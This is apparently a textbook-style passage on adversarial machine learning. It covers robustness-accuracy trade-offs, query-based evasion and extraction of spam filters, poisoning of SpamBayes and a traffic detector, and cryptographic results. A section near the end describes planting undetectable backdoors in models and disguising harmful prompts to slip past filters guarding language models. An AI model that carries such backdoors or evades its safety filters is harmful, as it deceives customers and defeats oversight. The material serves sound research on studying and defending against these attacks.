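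Suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This hardly affects the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1. But the adversary can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03·y to −0.03·y, which gives the weak features the distribution they would have under the opposite label. The averaging rule is then wrong 99.9 per cent of the time.

No cleverer combination of the features escapes the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any rule with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

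δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a rule with 99 per cent standard accuracy has at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, and one with 96 per cent has at most 76 per cent.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the features conflict, such as those where the strong feature is +1 but the weak features look like those of class −1. Without an adversary, this combination occurs when the label is −1 and the strong feature is wrong, which is 5 per cent of that class. Under attack, it occurs when the label is +1 and the strong feature is right, which is 95 per cent of that class. The inputs look the same in both cases, so a rule that predicts +1 for them is right under attack and wrong otherwise. The attacked case is 19 times as common, so each percentage point of error on ordinary inputs allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. Using only the strong feature reaches this limit, with 95 per cent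 accuracy both with and without an attack.

The theorem covers every possible rule, so neither unlimited data nor a richer hypothesis class can overcome the limit. Within this limit, a model's standard and robust accuracy still depend on how it is trained. Tsipras and colleagues studied support vector machines, a type of linear classifier, on data whose weak features were slightly stronger. Ordinary training gave a standard accuracy above 99 per cent and a robust accuracy below 1 per cent. Adversarial training, which repeatedly finds the worst change within the budget and adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the altered input, gave a standard and robust accuracy of p.

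This does not contradict Papernot and colleagues' remark about perfect classifiers, because no perfect classifier exists here. The theorem uses the corrupted-input definition. When the averaging rule fails, it still gives the label most likely for such an input in ordinary data, so it is wrong only relative to the original label.

The result also concerns one invented distribution, so the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states only that some distributions have this conflict.

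### Natural error and boundary error

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) splits robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change can push across the decision boundary. The spam filter misclassified 20 of 1,000 messages, and a spammer could fool it on another 300, so its natural error is 2 per cent, its boundary error 30 per cent and its robust error 32 per cent.

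In the example with 10,000 weak features, the averaging rule has a natural error of about 0.1 per cent and a boundary error of 99.7 per cent, while the rule that uses the strong feature has a natural error of 5 per cent and no boundary error. Robust error splits into these two parts for every classifier, but the split does not by itself imply a conflict between accuracy and robustness, since both parts could be zero. The same work used the split to develop TRADES, a training method that minimises a loss for natural accuracy plus a regularisation term that pushes the decision boundary away from the data. TRADES won the final round of an adversarial vision competition at the 2018 NeurIPS conference.

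### When the classes are far apart

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) describes a condition under which both errors can be zero. Suppose that any two inputs with different labels are more than 2r apart. Give every input the label of the nearest genuine input, meaning the nearest one that can occur without an adversary. If an adversary moves a message by at most r, the altered message is within r of the original, but still more than r from every genuine message of the other class. The rule therefore classifies it correctly. The rule's score can also change gradually. For a spam filter, it could be

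(distance to the nearest ham − distance to the nearest spam) / 2r

which changes by at most 1/r for each unit that the input moves.

If real data are like this, the loss of accuracy seen in practice must come from training methods or scarce data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. The nearest-input rule is impractical because it requires knowing every input that could occur.

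The two sides disagree about whether an adversary's budget is large enough to make inputs of one class look like ordinary inputs of the other. In the example Tsipras and colleagues give, the budget is large enough. Those who think accuracy and robustness are compatible often point to human vision. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

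Measuring distances between images in a dataset cannot establish whether a classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. With 10,000 weak features, two random inputs usually differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, while the adversary can change each feature by only 0.06. Any dataset of realistic size would look extremely well separated, yet no rule for this distribution is both highly accurate and robust. The gaps in the sample are wide because there are so many dimensions, even though the two classes overlap.

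Overlap does not always cause a conflict, however. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) derived the best possible classifiers for normally distributed classes. For two equally common classes of the same shape, and an adversary limited in straight-line distance, one rule minimises both standard and robust error, but no rule does so if one class is more common.

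Suppose a filter reduces each message to a score, with a mean of −2 for ham, a mean of 2 for spam and a standard deviation of 1, and 90 per cent of messages are ham. These are the error rates of two cutoffs when an adversary can shift any score by up to 1:

| Block messages scoring above | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (best without an adversary) | 1.2% | 8.7% |
| 1.10 (best with an adversary) | 1.9% | 7.0% |

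Because there is more ham than spam, the adversary can push many more ham messages than spam messages across the lower cutoff, so the best cutoff moves away from the ham. More data, more computing power or a different hypothesis class cannot remove this trade-off. With three classes, the change can be abrupt. In one of Dobriban and colleagues' examples, the middle class makes up 30 per cent of the data, and a classifier that never predicts it is more robust than the one with the best standard accuracy.

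The loss of accuracy falls quickly as the adversary's budget shrinks. If the adversary could shift scores by only 0.1, the best cutoff would be 0.58 instead of 0.55. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) gives more general bounds on how far robust training can displace a classifier's decision regions. With a rich enough hypothesis class, the loss is at most of order √ε or ε, depending on the case. This supports Nakkiran's earlier proposal that adversarial training loses accuracy because the hypothesis class is too simple. But whether a budget is small depends on the data. A change of 0.06 is tiny compared with the strong feature in the example above, but twice the size of the signal in each weak one.

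### How many parameters a smooth model needs

Robustness may also require a bigger model. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of a change in a model's output to the change in its input. A model with a small Lipschitz constant is smooth, so slightly changing the input cannot change the output much.

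Suppose there are n training inputs, each consisting of d numbers and scaled to a length of about 1, and that the labels are partly random. A model with k parameters fits them "below the noise level" if its training error is clearly smaller than that of the true underlying pattern, which means that it has memorised some of the randomness. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Bubeck and Sellke prove that any such model has

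Lipschitz constant ≥ √(n·d / k)

Roughly n parameters are enough to fit n labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about n·d, where d is the number of values in each input. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 values, that is about 150 million parameters instead of 50,000. A model that fits the same labels with 1.5 million parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10.

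The argument is easiest to follow when every label is +1 or −1 at random.

1. In a concentrated space with many dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. It cannot output +1 on a large share of inputs and −1 on another large share, so one of these outputs has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. A given function therefore fits n random labels with a probability of at most about exp(−n·d/L²).
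3. A model with k parameters can represent about exp(k) noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if k is at least about n·d/L².

The theorem requires that the inputs have this kind of concentration, or are a mixture of groups that do, and that the model's parameters are limited in size and affect its output smoothly. It also requires label noise, because a small smooth model might fit noiseless labels perfectly. A designer can avoid the law's conclusion by stopping training once the model's error falls to the noise level.

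Bubeck and Sellke show that about n·d parameters can be enough to fit n training points in d dimensions smoothly. Their model stores every training input with its label, outputs that label at the stored input, and lets the output fade to zero with distance. It works like a lookup table and gives no useful prediction for most new inputs. The law of robustness concerns how a model fits its training data, and they call its relation to robust generalisation an open problem.

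The figure of 150 million is also uncertain because it counts every number in an image as a separate dimension. Neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent, so photographs may vary in far fewer independent ways. If the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 were 30, the requirement would fall to 1.5 million parameters. For the 60,000 digits of MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. They compare this range with experiments in which robust networks did well with 200,000 to 3 million parameters.

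For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, they guess that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained robustly on it at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion, so they suggest that good robust models may have been missing because nobody had trained a large enough network. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. Multiplying that by 14 million images gives only 560 million parameters, which was within the range of existing networks. They call the comparison highly speculative, partly because the scale of the data also affects the relevant dimension.

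Later work clarifies which assumptions matter. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the concentration assumption for inputs in a bounded region, but its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is only about √(n/k), without the extra factor of d. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on parameter size for one common type of two-layer network and weakens the bound by only a logarithmic factor, though some limit is necessary for three-layer networks.

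Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, shows that the law holds under a weaker form of concentration, and also when the training examples depend on one another in a chain. He also derives explicit constants but does not optimise them. With these constants and the full 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the proven lower bound on the number of parameters needed for a Lipschitz constant of 1 is below 600. The law predicts how the required number of parameters grows with n and d much better than it predicts the number itself.

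*The Price of Robustness* (2026) measures robustness by the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which gives a different rate. According to Peter, a classifier that fits all n training examples has an average distance of at most order k/(n·√d), where k is now the logarithm of the number of rules in the class. To keep that distance fixed, k must grow as n·√d, which is about 2.8 million for CIFAR-10.

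Size alone does not make a model robust. Peter cites Bombari and colleagues (2023), who found that one simple type of network stayed fragile however large it was, while another achieved the smoothness that the law allows once it had about n·d parameters. Extra capacity can also let an adversary who controls some of the training data plant a backdoor.

### When more data widens the gap

If the loss of accuracy comes from too little data, collecting more should help. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, a learner that knows the threat model needs at most a constant factor more examples for robust learning than for ordinary learning. This improves on the bound of Montasser and colleagues, which involved the dual VC dimension. The result does not rule out a gap in the number of examples needed on easier distributions, such as the Gaussian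 one of Schmidt and colleagues.

In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) asked whether more training data narrows the gap between adversarially trained and standard models on unaltered inputs. They define this gap as the adversarially trained model's expected loss minus the standard model's. In their main example, each feature equals μ times the label y, plus normal noise with standard deviation σ, and the adversary can change each feature by up to ε. The model is linear, with every weight between −1 and 1, and its loss is −y times the weighted sum of the features.

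The standard learner multiplies each feature by the label, averages the result over the training set, and sets the weight to 1 or −1 to match the sign of the average. The robust learner does the same only if the average exceeds ε in absolute value. Otherwise it gives the feature a weight of zero, because the adversary could reverse the feature's effect.

If ε is smaller than μ, the gap first widens, because the standard learner finds the right signs sooner. With enough data, the robust learner's averages reliably exceed ε too, and the gap shrinks to zero. It keeps widening at least until the number of examples reaches

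max( 1.5, 2·ln(1 / (1 − ε/μ)) ) · (σ/μ)²

When σ is ten times μ, this is 150 examples for a budget of 0.5μ and about 920 for a budget of 0.99μ.

If ε is larger than μ, the gap widens with every additional example and levels off above zero, because more data makes the robust learner ignore the feature more reliably. The weak features of Tsipras and colleagues fall in this case, since the adversary's budget is twice their signal. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) finds a similar division for a simplified version of the networks behind language models. With unlimited data, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by a constant amount in some cases and not at all in others.

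Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, cites a proof by Min and colleagues that the robust model's loss on unaltered inputs can fall at first and then rise as training data is added. With few examples, a feature's average sometimes exceeds ε by chance, so the learner keeps a useful feature that it would drop with more data.

Chen and colleagues conclude that existing adversarial training provably cannot avoid the trade-off, but this goes further than their theorem, in which the gap disappears when the adversary is weak and data are unlimited. The robust model sometimes performs better than the standard one. In one-dimensional regression with a single training example, its expected loss is finite while the standard model's is infinite. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy on MNIST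 when there were few training images.

The choice of loss also exaggerates the gap. Halving every weight of a linear classifier changes Chen and colleagues' loss but none of the classifications. Hayes trained a one-dimensional linear classifier on Gaussian data with an adversarial budget of 20 times μ, large enough to reverse practically every training example. Its standard accuracy was 84.06 per cent, compared with 84.12 per cent without an adversary and a theoretical maximum of 84.13. Only the sign of the weight affects the classification, and although the weight stayed near zero during training, it was positive more often than negative. Non-linear models trained on CIFAR-10 did not perform well with such large budgets, so Hayes warns against drawing conclusions about non-linear models from linear classifiers on Gaussian data.

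## Theorems on adversaries with limited queries or computation

Most of the theorems so far assume an adversary who knows the model completely and has unlimited computing power. A spammer who tests messages on a webmail account is much weaker. They can only send a message, see whether the filter blocks it, and try again, so theorists measure how hard a filter is to evade by the number of attempts needed.

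### Evasion as a search

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) turned this into a mathematical problem. The adversary has an ideal message, which the filter blocks, and another message that the filter accepts. It knows the features and the type of classifier but not the classifier's parameters, and each query returns only "blocked" or "accepted". The adversary aims to find an accepted message whose difference from the ideal one is close to the smallest possible.

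The basic tool is a line search. Suppose the attacker changes the ideal message gradually, along a straight line towards an accepted one. It knows that a message with a cost of 1 is still blocked and that one with a cost of 64 gets through, and it wants to be within 10 per cent of the cheapest accepted message on the line. Each query tests the geometric mean of the two limits, which is √(1 × 64) = 8 at the start. If the filter's boundary lies at a cost of 20, the search goes like this:

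| Query | Cost tested | Answer | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | blocked | 8.0 and 64 |
| 2 | 22.6 | accepted | 8.0 and 22.6 |
| 3 | 13.5 | blocked | 13.5 and 22.6 |
| 4 | 17.4 | blocked | 17.4 and 22.6 |
| 5 | 19.9 | blocked | 19.9 and 22.6 |
| 6 | 21.2 | accepted | 19.9 and 21.2 |

The last accepted message costs at most 7 per cent more than the cheapest. If C⁻ is the cost of the accepted message at the start, C⁺ that of the blocked one and ε the tolerance, the number of queries is

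L = log₂( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) )

rounded up. Extra precision is cheap, since a tolerance of 1 per cent takes nine queries instead of six.

Lowd and Meek's attack on a linear filter with continuous features starts from a message very close to the boundary and runs a line search on each feature in turn. The distance a feature has to move before the filter's answer changes reveals its relative weight. The attacker then needs to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Suppose the score has to fall by 6. If one feature lowers it by 1.5 per unit of cost and another lowers it by 2, the total cost is 4 using only the first, 3 using only the second, and somewhere in between using any mixture.

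Word features are harder because a word is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot change it gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's answer is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Their attacker does not need this information. It starts from an accepted message and looks for changes it can undo, or pairs of changes it can replace with a single new one, without getting blocked. When no such step is left, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

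They tested this on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 1,000 common English words, the attacker needed a median of about 10,000 queries against one filter and 25,000 against the other. With 23,000 words, the medians rose to 119,000 and 261,000, and the worst run took 6.5 million. The cost of the disguised messages was never more than 50 per cent above the minimum possible. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first word that changed the filter's answer, which happened in 16 per cent of runs for one filter and 28 per cent for the other.

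### Filters with one convex side

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A linear filter divides the possible messages into two convex sets. For the sphere detector described earlier, only the set of points it accepts is convex. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues studied every classifier for which at least one of the two sets is convex.

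Suppose that the blocked set is convex and that cost is the total change summed over all features (p = 1 in the notation for norm balls). With two features, the messages with a cost of at most 8 form a diamond around the ideal message, and each of its four corners changes one feature by 8. If the filter blocks all four corners, then by convexity it blocks the whole diamond, so four queries rule out every message with a cost of at most 8. If the filter accepts a corner, the attacker has a lower-cost message than before. With D features the diamond has 2D corners, and the whole search takes at most 2·D·L queries, which is 12,000 for 1,000 features and a tolerance of 10 per cent. No method can guarantee success with fewer than D queries.

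The result is very different if cost is the ordinary straight-line distance (p = 2). The messages within a given distance form a ball, which bulges out between the corners of the diamond. With 100 features, the largest ball that fits inside a diamond has only a tenth of its radius, so blocked corners rule out very little. Nelson and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any attacker needs at least

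( (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1) )^((D − 2)/2)

queries. For 100 features and a tolerance of 10 per cent, this is more than 10³⁷. But an attacker willing to pay slightly over ten times the minimum can still use the 200 corners.

| Cost | Blocked set convex | Accepted set convex |
|---|---|---|
| Total change (p = 1) | polynomial | polynomial |
| Straight-line distance (p = 2) | exponential | polynomial |
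| Largest change to any feature (p = ∞) | exponential for a tolerance below 100% | polynomial |

A polynomial number of queries can still be very large. When the accepted set is convex, the attacker explores it by a random walk and repeatedly cuts away the part that cannot contain a message the attacker would prefer. This takes on the order of D⁵ queries, or ten billion for 100 features, ignoring constants and logarithms. The exponential results hold for the hardest filter with a convex blocked set, but not for every such filter. A linear filter is much easier to evade because its accepted set is convex too.

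These theorems don't cover most neural networks, because neither the accepted nor the rejected inputs have to form a convex set. The accepted inputs may form many separate regions, and a line search can miss the nearest one. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues suspected in *Classifier Evasion* that no efficient method works for all such classifiers, but they left open whether an attacker could exploit the structure of particular types.

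### Why evasion is easier than reconstruction

An attacker who reconstructs the filter's whole boundary can work out offline the smallest change that evades it, but this is more work than necessary. In many dimensions, a convex set can have so many facets and corners that mapping it takes exponentially many queries, while the diamond search takes a number roughly proportional to D.

Each answer to a query rules out some of the filters the attacker might be facing. An attacker that wants to reconstruct the boundary has to keep querying until all the remaining candidates classify almost every message the same way. Evading the filter requires only one message that is accepted and nearly optimal under every remaining candidate, even if the candidates classify other messages differently. For linear filters with continuous features, the two tasks take about the same number of queries, because finding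 the best feature to change already requires estimating the weights.

A designer therefore can't conclude that a filter is safe from evasion because nobody could reconstruct it.

### The adversary as a learner

An attacker may still want a copy of the model, to avoid paying for the original or to prepare attacks offline. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, point out that copying a model through queries, called model extraction, is the same task as active learning. An active learner chooses which examples somebody should label. In model extraction, the attacker is the learner and the victim's model supplies the labels. Any active learning algorithm that can make up its own examples is therefore an extraction attack with the same number of queries and the same accuracy.

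Suppose a filter blocks a message when its share of capital letters exceeds some cutoff. A learner given random examples needs on the order of 1,000 of them to locate the cutoff within a thousandth of the range. An attacker who chooses the examples needs ten, because each query halves the range that could contain the cutoff. To learn a linear rule on d features with error ε, a learner needs about d/ε random examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about d·log(1/ε) chosen ones.

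An attacker who cannot choose examples cleverly can still collect ordinary emails and have the filter label them. The PAC guarantee then applies to the attacker's learning, with the filter itself as the "true rule". The filter lies in the hypothesis class by definition, and its labels contain no errors. If the class has a small VC dimension, a modest number of emails is enough to learn a copy that agrees with the original on nearly all ordinary mail.

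A rule from a simple class generalises because a few examples determine its answers elsewhere, and for the same reason an adversary can recover it with a few queries. A lookup table does not generalise, and each query reveals only one entry. But a class with a large VC dimension does not guarantee protection, since a network from such a class may still have learned a simple rule.

A copy doesn't always help with evasion, either. In one of Lowd and Meek's examples, the filter accepts only two of all possible messages. The class of such filters has a VC dimension of 2, and a copy that blocks everything is almost perfect on typical mail. But an attacker who knows one accepted message and wants the other has to guess among about a billion candidates if there are 30 possible words.

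Chandrasekaran and colleagues used 900 queries to extract, almost exactly, a 64-feature linear classifier of handwritten digits. This would have cost nine cents at the price Amazon charged for predictions. Results for larger models are harder to interpret. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) questions reports such as the extraction of a version of the language model BERT with about 2,000 queries, because active learning research reports less impressive results in similar settings. It attributes most of the reported success to data the attacker already had. A threat model that limits queries but does not specify the attacker's own data can therefore overstate or understate the threat.

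### Coarse and randomised answers

If a linear model returns its numerical score, each query gives the attacker one equation in d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries reveal the model exactly. For the digit classifier, that is 65 queries instead of 900. Returning only the label multiplies the number of queries the attacker needs by about 14, which helps the defender but is hardly decisive at these prices.

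A defender could also give wrong answers at random. If the filter flips each answer independently with probability ρ, the attacker can repeat each query and take the majority. An attack that needs q queries without noise then needs about

8 / (1 − 2ρ)² · q · ln(q/δ)

where δ is the extra risk of failure that the attacker accepts. With ρ = 0.4, q = 900 and δ = 0.01, that is about two million queries. A better algorithm extracted the digit classifier with 36,546 queries, for $3.65. Honest users would have received the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, so this defence does far more harm to them than to the attacker.

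Noise that depends on the input works better. Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed answering each query with a slightly different linear model, drawn from a distribution of accurate models. The answers are reliable for typical inputs and close to random near the decision boundary, where active learners make most of their queries. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' tests, the best active learning algorithms failed against this defence, but a passive learner, which does not adapt its queries to earlier answers, still recovered the model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suspect that stopping extraction completely requires some loss of accuracy.

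A defender also has to decide how much to randomise. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes an analysis in which the best policy tended to be either to randomise uniformly among the classifiers, regardless of their individual accuracy, or not to randomise at all.

### Robust rules that nobody can find

Limits on computing power also affect the defender. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable. A robust classifier may not exist, finding one may take too much data, finding one may take too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. The paper's theorems make the data explanation less plausible and show that the computational explanation is possible.

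They prove that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, the natural logarithm is about 700, so tens of thousands of examples may be enough. The learner picks the candidate with the lowest robust error on those examples. But checking 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates one by one would take longer than the age of the universe.

They then construct a task on which no algorithm of a common kind can do much better. The inputs look like random noise from a normal distribution, except in a few hidden directions in which the two classes are far apart. A rule that uses those directions is very robust, but the averages, variances and many higher moments of the data along them match those of the noise, so ordinary statistics do not reveal the directions. A linear rule is easy to learn and accurate on unaltered inputs, but an adversary can defeat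 it with small changes.

The proof covers algorithms that learn only through statistical queries, which ask for approximate averages over the data, such as the share of spam that contains a given word. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, is one such algorithm. Even with extremely precise answers, these algorithms need exponentially many queries to learn a robust rule. The proof does not cover some methods, such as classifying an input by its nearest training example, but Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn expect the task to be hard for these methods too.

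*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) removes this restriction by relying on a standard cryptographic assumption instead. The robust rule in its task withstands changes about as large as the inputs. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) presents tasks with a different obstacle, where robust classification is possible but takes too much computation.

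All these tasks are artificial, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs is like them. But the tasks show why Montasser and colleagues' guarantee for classes of finite VC dimension may be of no practical use, since it puts no limit on the learner's running time.

### Robustness that only a very powerful adversary can break

Cryptographers routinely build systems that an adversary with unlimited time could break but a realistic one could not. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a classifier that is secure in this sense, using digital signatures. A signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but anyone with the matching public key can check.

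1. Take any classifier that is accurate but vulnerable to small changes.
2. Attach to every input a signature and the public key needed to check it. Store the key in an error-correcting code, so that a small change cannot turn it into a different key.
3. Let the new classifier check the signature before it answers. If the check fails, it rejects the input as tampered with.

An adversary who alters the input now needs a new signature for it. An adversary with unlimited time can find one by trying every possible string, and the total change is still small because signatures are short. An efficient adversary cannot do this without breaking the signature scheme. Garg and colleagues also give a version that must always output a label. An efficient adversary almost never fools it, while an unlimited one succeeds about half the time.

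They also prove a converse. If a classifier resists efficient adversaries better than unlimited ones, and inputs for the task are efficient to generate, then there is an efficient way to generate puzzles that almost always have a solution, but one that no efficient algorithm can find. Computational robustness of this kind therefore depends on something like cryptography.

The signatures protect an input against changes made after signing. In this construction, every input has its own fresh key, so a spammer who writes a message can sign it like anyone else. Photographs of stop signs have no signatures. Garg and colleagues present the result as evidence that computational hardness can help with robustness, and leave open whether it can do so in practical tasks such as image classification.

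### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

A dishonest supplier can use the same tools against its customers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that pays someone else to train its classifier. The supplier trains an honest model and adds a check for a valid signature hidden in small details of the input. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the supplier wants. The supplier holds the secret key, so it can trigger the backdoor on any input by changing that input slightly. Without the key, no efficient test based on queries can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the honest one. Others who see the backdoor used also don't learn how to use it on new inputs.

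Someone who could read the model's code might notice the signature check. For one simple type of network, whose first layer consists of random numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues therefore hide the backdoor in those numbers, which have a secret pattern but look like ordinary random draws. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the tampered network from an honestly trained one, even given all the parameters and the training data.

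This also limits what a test of robustness can establish. A backdoored model can be indistinguishable from a robust one even though the supplier can find an adversarial example for every input. Manoj and Blum's defence does not help here, because it works only if the defender trains the model.

Cryptographers have since applied similar reasoning to chatbots. Developers often put a small filter that is cheap to run in front of a language model to block harmful prompts. In 2025, Goldwasser and others proved, again under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models an attacker can disguise a harmful prompt so that no filter with much less computing power than the model can distinguish it from a harmless one. The model can still recover the hidden request. The theorem does not rule out filters about as powerful as the model they protect, but these would be correspondingly more expensive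 to run.

### When such limits are safe to assume

A limit on queries is reasonable when the operator controls every way of getting answers from the model. Publishing the parameters removes the limit, and an attacker with a good surrogate may need few queries or none. Charging for access is a weak barrier on its own. At $0.0001 a query, the median of 261,000 queries in Lowd and Meek's hardest setting would cost only $26, and the attacker can reuse the resulting message until the filter changes. Sending that many test emails would be conspicuous, but *Classifier Evasion* notes that attackers open several accounts or slow down their probing, so the operator has to count queries across accounts.

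The operator also needs to know how many queries an attack on this model would take, and the theorems rarely provide that number. The exponential lower bounds apply to the hardest classifier in a class, which is unlikely to be the one in use. The upper bounds assume an attacker who begins with almost no information, so a better-informed one may need far fewer queries. It is safer to set the query limit well below what the best known attack needs, and to treat it as a way of slowing attackers down.

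Assuming that an adversary has limited computation is safest when defeating the system provably requires breaking a cryptographic scheme that experts have long failed to break. Few learned systems have such a proof. For the others, the evidence is usually that known attacks have failed, and a better algorithm could succeed. *Computational Concentration of Measure* gives an efficient attack for inputs with independent components, so assuming limited computation does not help the defender in that case.

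Customers have limited computing power too, so no practical inspection of a finished model can rule out a backdoor. A customer who doesn't trust the supplier has to verify how the supplier trained the model, including where the random numbers came from.

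## Experiments that vary what the adversary knows and controls

Theorems can cover every adversary within a stated limit, but they usually assume an idealised learner. Researchers can run experiments on learners much closer to those in use, although the results cover only the attacks they tried. By keeping the learner fixed and changing the adversary, they can measure how much a particular piece of knowledge or control helps the adversary.

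### How good a word list does a spammer need?

Nelson tested SpamBayes on a public collection of 92,189 emails, slightly more than half of them spam. For most experiments he trained the filter on an inbox of 10,000 messages, added attack emails in stages, retrained, and measured how much new legitimate mail the filter misclassified. The user always labelled the attack emails as spam, except in one experiment described below.

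He represented the attacker's knowledge as a list p, which gives the probability that each token will occur in the victim's next legitimate email. The attacker chooses a set of tokens a for the attack emails to maximise

E[ spam score of x after training on a ]

where x is an email drawn according to p. Adding a token to the attack generally raises that token's score and leaves the others alone, so the attacker should add every token that might occur. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail has to include all possible tokens, while one who knows exactly which email to block needs only the tokens in it.

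Nobody can send an email containing every possible token, but Nelson simulated one to find the most damage this type of attack could do. These are the results with 101 attack emails, or 1 per cent of the training set:

| Words in each attack email | Legitimate mail misclassified |
|---|---|
| Every possible token | 96% |
| The 90,000 most common on Usenet | 37% |
| The 25,000 most common on Usenet | 19% |
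| The 98,568 in the Aspell dictionary | 18% |

The shorter Usenet list did as much damage as a dictionary four times its length, because it contains the slang and misspellings that people use. Knowing which words people use therefore mainly let the attacker send shorter emails. An attacker with a realistic list can fall far short of the theoretical worst case, as the gap between 19 and 96 per cent shows, although Nelson thinks most users would abandon the filter in either case.

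The figure of 1 per cent understates the attacker's share of the training data, because SpamBayes learns from tokens and the attack emails are very long. When they made up 2 per cent of the messages, the 25,000-word emails together contained about 1.8 times as many tokens as all the clean mail, and those with the Aspell dictionary contained 7 times as many. The operator could refuse to train on very long messages, since fewer than 1 per cent of the legitimate ones exceeded 5,000 tokens. But an attacker could then divide the list of 25,000 words among five messages, so the limit would force the attacker to send more messages without preventing the attack.

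### Blocking one particular email

For the focused attack, Nelson reports that knowing 30 per cent of the target's tokens was enough to change its classification "virtually 100% of the time". Another of his own experiments gives a weaker result. It used inboxes of about 1,000 messages, with attack emails making up 1 per cent:

| Target's tokens known | Still classified as ham | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
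| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

With 30 per cent of the tokens known, nearly a third of the targets were unaffected and most of the others became "unsure". If the user leaves unsure mail in the inbox, the victim will still see the message, and an attacker who wants a competitor's bid to go to the spam folder has to know most of its words. The attack did better with the larger inbox, where knowing half of the tokens was enough to get 75 per cent of the targets classified as spam and the rest as unsure.

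An attack with only partial knowledge of the target can work because training on the attack emails greatly raises the scores of the tokens they contain, while the scores of the target's other tokens fall only slightly.

Nelson also varied who controls the labels. In the "pseudospam" attack, the spammer sends harmless-looking text with the same headers as its later advertisements. Without an attack, SpamBayes failed to recognise about 10 per cent of those advertisements as spam. If the user labelled the harmless messages as ham and they made up about 1 per cent of the training set, it failed to recognise more than 80 per cent. If the user labelled them as spam, the main effect was that the filter failed to recognise up to about 15 per cent of ordinary spam. The threat model for SpamBayes excludes the more damaging version, so it relies on users to notice such messages and label them as spam.

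### What an attacker learns from one network link

For the traffic detector on the Abilene network, Nelson used records from 2004 that divide each week into 2,016 five-minute intervals. He trained the detector on one week and tested it on the next, choosing two weeks on which it did especially well without an attack. He then simulated a flood on each of 144 routes in every interval, about 290,000 floods in total. The detector missed 3.67 per cent of them when its training data were clean.

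The attacker could add enough chaff to increase average traffic on the affected links by 10 per cent. The locally informed attacker, who saw only the traffic on its entry link, raised the share of missed floods to 28 per cent. The globally informed attacker raised it to 38 per cent, and the uninformed attacker was less successful than either.

Full knowledge therefore added about 34 percentage points to the miss rate, and 24 of those came from seeing a single link. The globally informed attacker also knew future traffic, so seeing the whole network probably adds less than the remaining 10 or so points. Keeping network-wide traffic figures secret would give an operator little protection against someone who had broken into one entry point.

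Letting the attacker add more traffic made much more difference. With 30 per cent extra traffic, the globally informed attacker could hide about 90 per cent of the floods, though Nelson points out that this much added traffic might itself attract attention. The locally informed attacker needed only about 20 per cent extra to make the detector little better than random guessing. This held across all alarm thresholds, so making the detector more sensitive would not have solved the problem.

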